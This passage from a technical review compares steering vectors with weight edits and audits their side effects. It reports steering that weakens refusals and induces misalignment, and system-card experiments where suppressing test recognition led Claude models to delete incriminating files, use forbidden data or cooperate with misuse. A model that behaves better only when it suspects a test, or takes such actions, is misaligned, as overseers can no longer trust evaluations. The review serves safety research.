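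They then suppressed all three traits together by adding up the separate vectors or weight changes. The trait columns show scores for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and lower is better.

| Method | Llama: traits | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: traits | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95 / 98 / 92 | 77% | 70 / 80 / 65 | 79% |
| Steering | 17 / 56 / 28 | 55% | 1 / 29 / 3 | 6% |
| Training-free edit | 0 / 2 / 2 | 79% | 0 / 1 / 0 | 70% |
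| Task vectors | 0 / 45 / 6 | 33% | 3 / 32 / 7 | 74% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0 / 6 / 6 | 2% | 0 / 0 / 7 | 61% |

Steering lost its advantage of preserving other abilities when the vectors were combined. Each vector on its own left Qwen's arithmetic accuracy at 74% or higher, but their sum reduced it to 6%, probably because the vectors overlap. Adding weight changes together can also reduce accuracy. Each task vector alone left Llama's arithmetic accuracy almost unchanged, but the three together cut it by more than half. Lower strengths would probably have preserved more accuracy with both methods, but with less suppression.

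The training-free edits combined best, but Llama's coherence on the sycophancy questions still fell from 90 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61 with all three edits.

### Personality scores

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested weight merging on the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten combinations of trait and level, and computed the task vectors. They then asked the models questions from a standard personality inventory and had a GPT model grade the answers from 1 to 5.

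A single task vector gave fine control over the trait. The grades correlated above 0.9 with the vector's strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 2. In Llama, the task vector could vary agreeableness from 1.1 to 4.9, while Neuron-level Personality Trait Intervention (NPTI) covered only 3.0 to 4.2. NPTI is a form of activation steering, but it changes the activity of selected neurons inside the layers and adds no vector to the residual stream, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

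Control weakened when Sun and colleagues set all five traits in one model. The table shows the average correlation of each trait's intended level with the interview grades and with the model's choice of words when it described itself.

| Method | Interview grades | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| NPTI | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
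| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to change the interview grades, and about equal to the best merge on choice of words. DARE improved both merging methods. The task vectors overlapped considerably, with cosines above 0.3, perhaps because they all also encoded the general style of the training dialogues. The ability to follow instructions dropped when the five strengths added up to more than 2, which ruled out large effects on every trait at once.

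Subtraction worked badly. Removing the vector for high openness lowered Llama's openness grade from 4.24 to 2.28, as intended. Removing the vector for low openness should have raised the grade but also lowered it, to 3.44. The same happened with the other four traits, although the paper's text describes the scores as rising. Some answers contained disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which suggests that subtraction removed part of the model's ability to talk like a person.

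Task vectors transferred between related models. When Sun and colleagues merged the English-trained personality vectors into Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, the grades moved in the intended direction. The vectors also raised extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9 in a model trained to role-play as Beethoven.

### Merges found by evolutionary search

The merges so far give every task vector the same strength or use a few preset values. Evolutionary search looks for a separate coefficient for each one, much as Steer2Adapt does for steering vectors. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, proceed as follows for N fine-tuned models:

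1. Start with 2N lists of coefficients, including equal weights, each model alone, and random values.
2. Build the merged model for each list and score it on a small validation set.
3. Call the best 30% of all lists tried so far winners and the rest losers. Train a small network to move losers towards the winners' average, and a second one to reverse the move. The reverse network helps to stop the first from turning every list into the same one.
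4. Use the first network to propose new lists, score them, and keep the best.
5. After several repetitions, treat the best merged models as the new starting models and begin another round.

Jiang and colleagues merged ten versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on a different kind of instruction data. Searching for a good merge helped mainly when the merge had a single purpose. The original model solved 15.5% of the GSM8K test problems, the best single version 32.5% and a task-arithmetic merge 26.0%. A search aimed at GSM8K found a merge that solved 43.4%. When the search aimed for one merge to use on eight benchmarks, that merge solved only 24.8% of the GSM8K problems. Its average score over all eight was 0.380, compared with 0.364 for task arithmetic and 0.405 for the best single version.

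Searching for a good merge takes a lot of compute because every trial requires building and testing a whole model. Crisostomi describes a method that estimates a merge's score from a small set of questions, which reduces the compute needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. Searches over steering vectors don't require building a model.

Jiang and colleagues measure accuracy on benchmarks, not the strength of a behaviour, so their gains can't be compared with those from steering. The closest available comparison is HeRD-Merging, which trains its corrections instead of evolving coefficients. On the three writing styles, it beat plain task arithmetic by only 1.7 percentage points.

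### Merges that stack layers

A merge can also stack whole layers from different models without changing the layers' weights. For example, an engineer can pass the output of one model's tenth layer to another model's eleventh if both residual streams have the same width. The merged model can have more layers than either source model. Unlike a task vector or a steering vector, a stack has no strength that the engineer can reduce gradually. A layer may also receive activations unlike any it received in training.

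None of *First-Order Steering*, *Training-Free Task Vectors*, *Personality Vector* and *EvoGM* compares steering with stacked models or with merges found by evolutionary search on a behavioural scale. Their evidence that weight changes have larger effects therefore applies to adding task vectors and similar edits, mostly in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

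## Audits of side effects

A steering vector can cause side effects in two ways. General damage is harm that any vector of the same size would cause, because adding it moves activations away from values that the later layers can handle. Entanglement is a change specific to the vector's direction, which carries a second concept along with the intended one. For example, a friendliness vector might contain part of a compliance direction, and so make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

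Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory implies that weaker steering reduces the loss of text quality more than it reduces the target effect. But weaker steering reduces the shift in an entangled concept by the same fraction as the target effect, because both are proportional to the steering strength α. Reducing entanglement without losing the target effect therefore requires a different vector or a different way of applying it.

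### Two controls

A researcher can measure general damage by steering with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and tokens. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to any concept direction, so it adds very little of any one concept. If the steering vector lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points and random vectors lower it by 5 on average, only 1 point is due to the steering vector's direction.

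Random vectors may still underestimate general damage. Activations on ordinary text vary much more along some directions than others, and a push along a direction with little variation may have little effect on the later layers. A vector computed from the same activations with shuffled labels, like the one Yang and colleagues used as a control, is probably closer to a real steering vector in this respect.

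Random vectors can also make models comply with harmful requests more often, according to a study by Korznikov and colleagues cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026). A rise in compliance alone therefore doesn't show that a vector is entangled with refusal.

The second control is to reverse the vector. Let Δ₊ and Δ₋ be the changes in some measure when the vector is added and subtracted at the same strength. Entanglement should change sign and general damage should not, so roughly

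entanglement = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

general damage = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

If adding the vector raises refusals of harmless requests by 9 points and subtracting it lowers them by 5, entanglement accounts for 7 points and general damage for 2. This split is unreliable when the measure starts near 0% or 100% and can move only one way. It also fails when the push is so large that the model no longer responds in proportion, because a concept can then have the same effect in both directions.

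### Knowledge and coherence

An early audit, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20 in arbitrary units. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 for every feature, and fell sharply outside that range. The loss looks like general damage to the model, because the safe range was the same for such different features. Few users would choose strengths outside that range, since some of them made the model unusable.

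Inside the safe range, Anthropic found changes that look more like entanglement. Steering a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised a gender-bias score by 10%, but also an age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A neutrality feature and a multiple-perspectives feature both reduced bias on all nine dimensions tested, although the neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on the bias questions. The scores came from ten sampled answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

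*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified refusal features in the small model Phi-3 Mini. The model then refused harmless requests more often and did worse on tests of facts and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so refusals can't explain the lower scores.

Later work on social bias has used vectors fitted to labelled examples. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors, one for each kind of bias. They tuned on one bias test and report average improvements of 12.8% on that test and of 8.3% and 1% on two others, so much of the benefit may be specific to the tuning data.

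*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured larger losses with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. The tool takes a description of a behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish examples of the behaviour from examples without it, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers tested 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, on 171 multiple-choice knowledge questions that the models had to reason through in writing. A judge graded behaviour and coherence on a scale up to 5.

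| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
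| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Compared with no steering, Auto Steer raised the behaviour grade by about half a point but lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. The losses varied widely between styles. Steering the smaller model to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational reduced it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Some of this loss occurred because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

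Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage to the steering mechanism rather than to the styles, because prompting for the same styles did not reduce accuracy. But prompting barely changed the larger model's behaviour, so the two effects being compared were not equally strong. The study's main comparison also has no random vectors, so it can't separate general damage from entanglement. They tested only one steering strength, the vendor's default. Some users would have kept it, but anyone who read the smaller model's answers would probably have turned it down.

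Weaker steering does much less harm to knowledge and reasoning. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which low strengths changed behaviour while preserving capabilities, and Yang and colleagues found that low strengths could improve some measures in their composite of side effects. Bao and colleagues' vectors reduced arithmetic performance, which suggests that multi-step calculation may be more fragile.

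### Changes in other safety-related behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 18 datasets. They steered the models to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias or, as a test of robustness, suppress refusal, and looked for side effects on behaviours such as sycophancy, moral judgement and political opinion.

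To keep the interventions realistic, the researchers discarded any setting that changed the predicted next token too much on ordinary instructions. They summarised the side effects as the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target, so changes of +3, −4 and 0 points give √(25/3), or about 2.9. They call the result entanglement, but it also includes improvements, general damage and random variation between runs.

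With the filter on, average side effects on reasoning stayed below 2 points. Average side effects on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement exceeded 10 points in Llama and were around 5 in the other two models. A knowledge test alone would therefore have missed most of the change.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Across the benchmark, the largest political shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. These shifts were strongest with the filter off. Suppressing refusal lowered moral judgement scores by as much as 26%, but barely changed them in Qwen. The largest single drop in any score was 76%, on a social behaviour.

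The intended effects were often small. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect one, and reducing one kind of bias sometimes worsened the other. For hallucination, the best ratio of improvement to side effects was 1.76% of the gap closed for each point of change elsewhere. Someone who steers a model to reduce bias may therefore get a small improvement while also changing behavior they didn't measure.

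### Safeguards

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied how ordinary difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness affect refusal. They tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a judge found the model had complied with.

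Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were largest on requests worded to get around safeguards. On plain harmful requests, the change was usually below 15 points, but steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42%. The steering strengths were in the normal range for such vectors, so extreme settings don't explain these changes.

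The names of the traits were a poor guide to the effect. Vectors for coordination with other AIs and for opposition to LGBTQ rights both made models safer by this measure. The cosine between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect better. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For one type of attack, this cosine had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the rise in attack success per unit of strength in the five larger models. A cosine lower by 0.1 went with a rise of about 18 more points per unit of strength in Qwen 14B and about 4 more in Llama 2 7B. There was no such relationship in Qwen 3B.

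The rise per unit of strength was the difference between the results at 1.5 and −1.5, divided by 3. General damage cancels out of that difference, so the strong correlation reflects only entanglement. Entanglement also changed how often models refused harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced these false refusals, while the vector against LGBTQ rights, which lies partly along the refusal direction, increased them sharply.

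*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a later paper from two members of the same group, provides data for the reversed-vector control. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards and away from corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success averaged over these behaviours and seven kinds of request, with changes in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above.

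| Model | Unsteered | Change at α = 1 | Change at α = −1 | Entanglement | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | +10.5 | −7.6 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | +17.8 | −5.0 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | +11.0 | +3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

In Qwen 7B, the side effect is almost entirely entanglement. In Llama, steering in either direction weakened safeguards, which suggests general damage. But the split between entanglement and general damage is less reliable for Llama, because attack success started at 1.5% and could hardly fall. Averaging over behaviours could also hide entanglement if adding one behaviour's vector weakened safeguards and subtracting another's did too.

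Vectors made for practical purposes can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Steering Externalities* reports this effect with vectors computed from harmless data, including vectors meant to improve reasoning or output formatting.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. The best-known case is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector taken from such a model causes the same misbehaviour in the original model. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received an answer a judge rated both harmful and coherent.

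| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in every model, and a second set of 300 requests gave the same result. However, the steering vector was scaled well above its natural length. In a separate test of five strengths on Qwen 27B, the share of harmful answers was 0.3% at the lowest strength, 37% at the middle one and 0% at the highest. Only 4 of the 313 answers at the highest strength were coherent, so an audit that counted harmful answers without checking coherence could make a broken model look safe.

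As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector in the same way from a model trained on secure code. Steering Qwen 27B with it produced no harmful answers, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, but weaker evidence than a random vector of equal length would give, because the researchers did not rescale the two vectors to the same length and the secure-code vector may have been shorter.

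This may not be emergent misalignment in the original sense. Earlier work distinguished it from a simple loss of refusal, because models fine-tuned on insecure code could still refuse direct harmful requests while misbehaving in open-ended conversation. Both tests here consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure refusal. They do show that a vector from a narrow coding task can weaken safeguards on subjects unrelated to code.

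### Making a vector perpendicular to a known direction

If a vector weakens safeguards because it overlaps with the refusal direction, the obvious remedy is to subtract its component along that direction. If the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction is c, the corrected vector keeps √(1 − c²) of its length. For c = −0.28 that is 96%, so removing a small overlap should weaken the target effect only slightly, unless the target behaviour depends on that component.

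In the five larger models that Li and colleagues tested, removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, which is surprising given correlations above 0.9. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers can rebuild the part that was removed. The average also includes both increases and decreases in attack success from all sources, so any change caused by general damage would remain.

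Li and Kasneci instead learn the direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful requests, while limiting both the change in the target behaviour and the rise in false refusals. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of that name. The table gives average attack success at α = 1, and the share of the target effect that remained, averaged over steering in both directions.

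| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steered, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Target effect kept with the learned direction removed | 105% | 88% | 113% |

The learned direction worked far better than the standard refusal direction, including on three kinds of attack absent from its training. The main drawback was in Qwen 14B, where adding the corrected vector kept only about 75% of the target effect. On borderline harmless requests, false refusals in Llama were up to 4 points higher than with the original vector, though never much above the unsteered level. Both limits in the procedure proved necessary, as removing them raised false refusals of harmless requests by 50 points in one test.

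Removing more than one direction did not help overall. A power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B kept its full effect of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale with one direction removed, but removing a second reduced the effect to 0.5 and improved safety only slightly.

### Training against side effects

Another remedy is to optimise the whole vector. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary steering vector and adjusts it to try to make activations at a later layer match those of the steered model on prompts where steering is useful, and those of the unsteered model on prompts where it does harm. The vector keeps its original length, and 32 prompts of each kind are enough.

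In Qwen 2.5 7B, a corrigibility vector raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. The optimised vector lowered the rate to about the unsteered level or below while preserving the effect on multiple-choice questions. Making the original vector perpendicular to the refusal direction did not fully restore safety in Qwen, and it weakened the target effect in Llama.

The side effects were much larger when steering targeted refusal itself. Aravindan and colleagues used a vector that makes models refuse more, then optimised it so that models would still answer harmless requests.

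| Model and vector | Full compliance with harmless requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, optimised vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, optimised vector | 41.0% | 20.3% |

The original vector lowered attack success in Qwen by 18 points, but the optimised one lowered it by only 5, losing about 73% of the intended effect. In Llama, the optimised vector lost half of the effect. Attack success in unsteered Qwen differs by about 4 points between the two experiments, so the remaining 5-point effect is not much larger than the variation between tests.

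Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the model as well as the vector. They replace the feed-forward step at the steered layer with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. They train this network to produce a strong target effect under steering, to keep answers to harmful requests unchanged under the same steering, and to keep output unchanged when steering is off. They aim to give the target behaviour and refusal separate units, so that steering one disturbs the other less. Engineers can then fit an ordinary steering vector inside the new network.

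With trained vectors for corrigibility, attack success on three unfamiliar sets of harmful requests fell from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma 3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma 3 12B. The effect on corrigibility hardly changed in the 4B model and increased in the 12B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, attack success also fell, and the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 74.1% to 84.7%. Difference-in-means vectors also became safer in all three models, but their effect on corrigibility was preserved less consistently. Yu and colleagues tested only one target behaviour and used fairly strong steering throughout, at twice the nominal size. The remedy also requires the engineer to train and install a new part of the model, which removes one attraction of steering.

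### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering leaves most inputs unsteered, so it can limit both general damage and entanglement. Siu and colleagues compared it with steering on every input, with and without their filter for mild settings. Turning the filter off increased the effect on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the side effects. Conditional steering affected refusal about as much as unfiltered steering did, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects.

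Conditional steering did worse on social bias because questions that test for bias resemble ordinary requests, so the condition often triggered when it should not have. A condition also does not prevent a bad vector's side effects on inputs where it triggers. In Llama, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased, less accurate on moral questions and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

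## Observations of steering in large and deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had about 70 billion. Adding a vector requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the leading commercial models rarely give outsiders. Public knowledge about steering in those models therefore comes mainly from their developers, and most of it from Anthropic.

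### Steering Llama 3.3 70B in both directions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses prompts to pressure six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but adds a vector to only one of them, Llama 3.3 70B. The vector targets Llama's habit of asking a clarifying question instead of answering when a request is slightly inappropriate, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama did this on 42 of 100 requests.

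The table shows how often Llama asked a question on the 50 test requests when steered with the layer-40 difference in means described earlier.

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Compared with no steering, adding the vector raised the rate by up to 46 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the rate by up to 40. The rise from 0% to 86% reported in the paper's abstract compares the strongest subtraction with the strongest addition. At strengths of 3 and 6, subtraction had about three times as much effect on the log-odds per unit as addition, although the two lowest non-zero rates are based on only two and eight answers.

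A typical activation at layer 40 has a length of 12.1, so the largest pushes were about as long as the activation. Pushes of that size often ruin the text, but the answers stayed fluent and on task, perhaps because a clarifying question is a normal response to such requests, while a remark about a bridge usually isn't.

The paper also reports that removing the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the chosen direction, but the control doesn't cover the experiment in the table. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, an activation of length 12.1 has a component of only about 0.13 along a random direction, so removing that component changes the activation far less than adding a vector of length 12.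 Nobody has shown how adding a random vector of that length would affect the rate.

Part of the vector may represent the request rather than Llama's decision about how to respond. A classifier trained on activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which did not write any of the answers, predicted which requests would get a question in response with 72% accuracy (chance is 50%), compared with 87% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The small model's activations could only have reflected properties of the prompts, such as their ambiguity. Adding the vector may therefore work partly by causing the later layers to process clear requests as if they were ambiguous.

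### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering in a commercial model is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that anyone could use for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had found a sparse-autoencoder feature that activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and amplified this feature while the model generated its answers.

Users switched the steered model on by clicking a small bridge icon. Its answers were likely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question. When someone asked how to spend $10, its answer was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reason given was the bird's orange colour.

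The demonstration showed that one feature can dominate a large model's answers while leaving them readable. It is weak evidence of how often steering works, because Anthropic picked a feature that made a good demonstration. Robertson and colleagues had only modest success when they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the same bridge.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has since used steering mainly to examine models before release. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. A model may behave well in these tests because it recognises them as tests, and then behave worse in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers subtract directions linked to recognising tests, run the same scenarios again, and see whether the behaviour changes.

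Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a steering experiment with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for two short prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They chose the strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't badly damage the text, and used a classifier to discard garbled answers.

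The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. The table shows the effect on its behaviour in this test and two others. The steered column gives the result for the most effective vector.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
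|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Most vectors had less effect than the best one. In the first test, steering with them mostly produced misaligned actions at rates of 1% to 5%, or not at all.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the effect of the sparse-autoencoder features. The control is less informative about the other four vectors because they had different lengths.

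The rates are rough estimates. If 8 of 100 answers are misaligned, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The first test therefore can't show whether a steered Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than an unsteered Sonnet 4, though the gap between them is much wider on the research-sabotage test.

Random features also can't rule out that the vectors are entangled with ethical behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely, because neither the feature labels nor the prompts refer to good or bad conduct. This is limited reassurance, since Li and colleagues found that a trait's name was a poor guide to how its vector affected refusal. Measuring the angle between each of the 14 vectors and the model's refusal direction would be an easy further check.

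One answer shows how hard these results can be to interpret. In a scenario about leaked company techniques, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one of the vectors suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether to do so. Perhaps the model had recognised the test without mentioning it, and suppressing that recognition changed its behaviour. Anthropic also suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or impaired its reasoning.

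The researchers then tested the vectors in longer conversations based on 50 scenarios, in which another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour. They had to lower the steering strength to keep the text coherent. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked as off limits, while the steered model used the data and noted that this broke the rules. In most of the added misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. No vector made Sonnet 4.5 score worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

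An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive. Suppressing almost any of the vectors eliminated its mentions of testing, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions rose above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier snapshot and tried to predict from four of the features which ones were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. So although steering with the features can change the model's behaviour, they explain little of how it varies without steering.

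Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because the model's weights and the feature dictionary are private, and the card doesn't give the steering strengths. The card does list the feature labels and the wording of the prompts, but independent researchers could at most try the same prompt pairs on an open model.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and another on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the later experiment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests.

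Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more readily in real conversations than it does in tests. Alternatively, it may detect misuse partly by reasoning about whether a situation is a test, and would do the same in real conversations. If so, the vector removes useful suspicion, and the steered model's behavior doesn't reliably show how the unsteered model behaves in use. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very hard to test which explanation is right.

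A more basic problem, he notes, is that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on recognition that the model didn't put into words. If the vectors mostly suppress the remarks but not the recognition, the experiment underestimates how much recognition affects behaviour.

The same pattern appeared in Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic suppressed vectors for recognising tests, sensitivity to being monitored, and pretending to be aligned. The model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even when steered, it showed less misaligned behaviour than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

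Anthropic also used steering to investigate why Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions, such as running destructive commands, while working as an agent. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4b*, adding vectors for positive emotions such as peacefulness made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding vectors for frustration or paranoia, or for careful or perfectionist personas, made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

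Observations of the unsteered model also support this result, which is evidence that the test-recognition experiments mostly lack. Just before destructive actions, the unsteered model's activations lay further than usual along the positive-emotion directions and less far along the negative-emotion and carefulness directions. The result also suggests that an engineer who steers an agent to sound calm and friendly might make it more reckless, and that a test of its tone wouldn't detect the change.

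More recent cards focus more on reading internal states than on changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. During a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the tool described the exchange as something a grader would score, although the conversation never mentioned grading. The card's analysis of internal states includes no steering test, so it doesn't show whether the model would have treated the user differently without that representation.

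For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a judge model used such descriptions of activations to decide whether recognising a test had affected a choice the model made. It found evidence of this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a description of an activation can suggest a cause, but testing it requires an intervention. Steering is one, and Anthropic had used it on earlier models, with the difficulties described above.

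### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Steering was nearly used in an ordinary product in June 2026, and may have been used briefly. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. If a request concerned, for example, the training infrastructure for a large language model, the safeguards would make the answer less useful without the user being told. The card listed changing the prompt, steering vectors, and a light form of fine-tuning as possible methods.

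Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Claude now passes such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 confirms that an earlier version described a different form of the safeguards.

The list of methods doesn't show that Anthropic ever applied a steering vector to a customer's request. It is interesting mainly because the methods were meant to make the model less capable, whereas other uses of steering try to change a behaviour while keeping the model capable. Users of Golden Gate Claude knew that the model was steered and could see the effect, but a customer who received slightly worse code would have had no practical way to tell whether steering, prompting or the difficulty of the task was responsible.

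### Models that report or resist a vector

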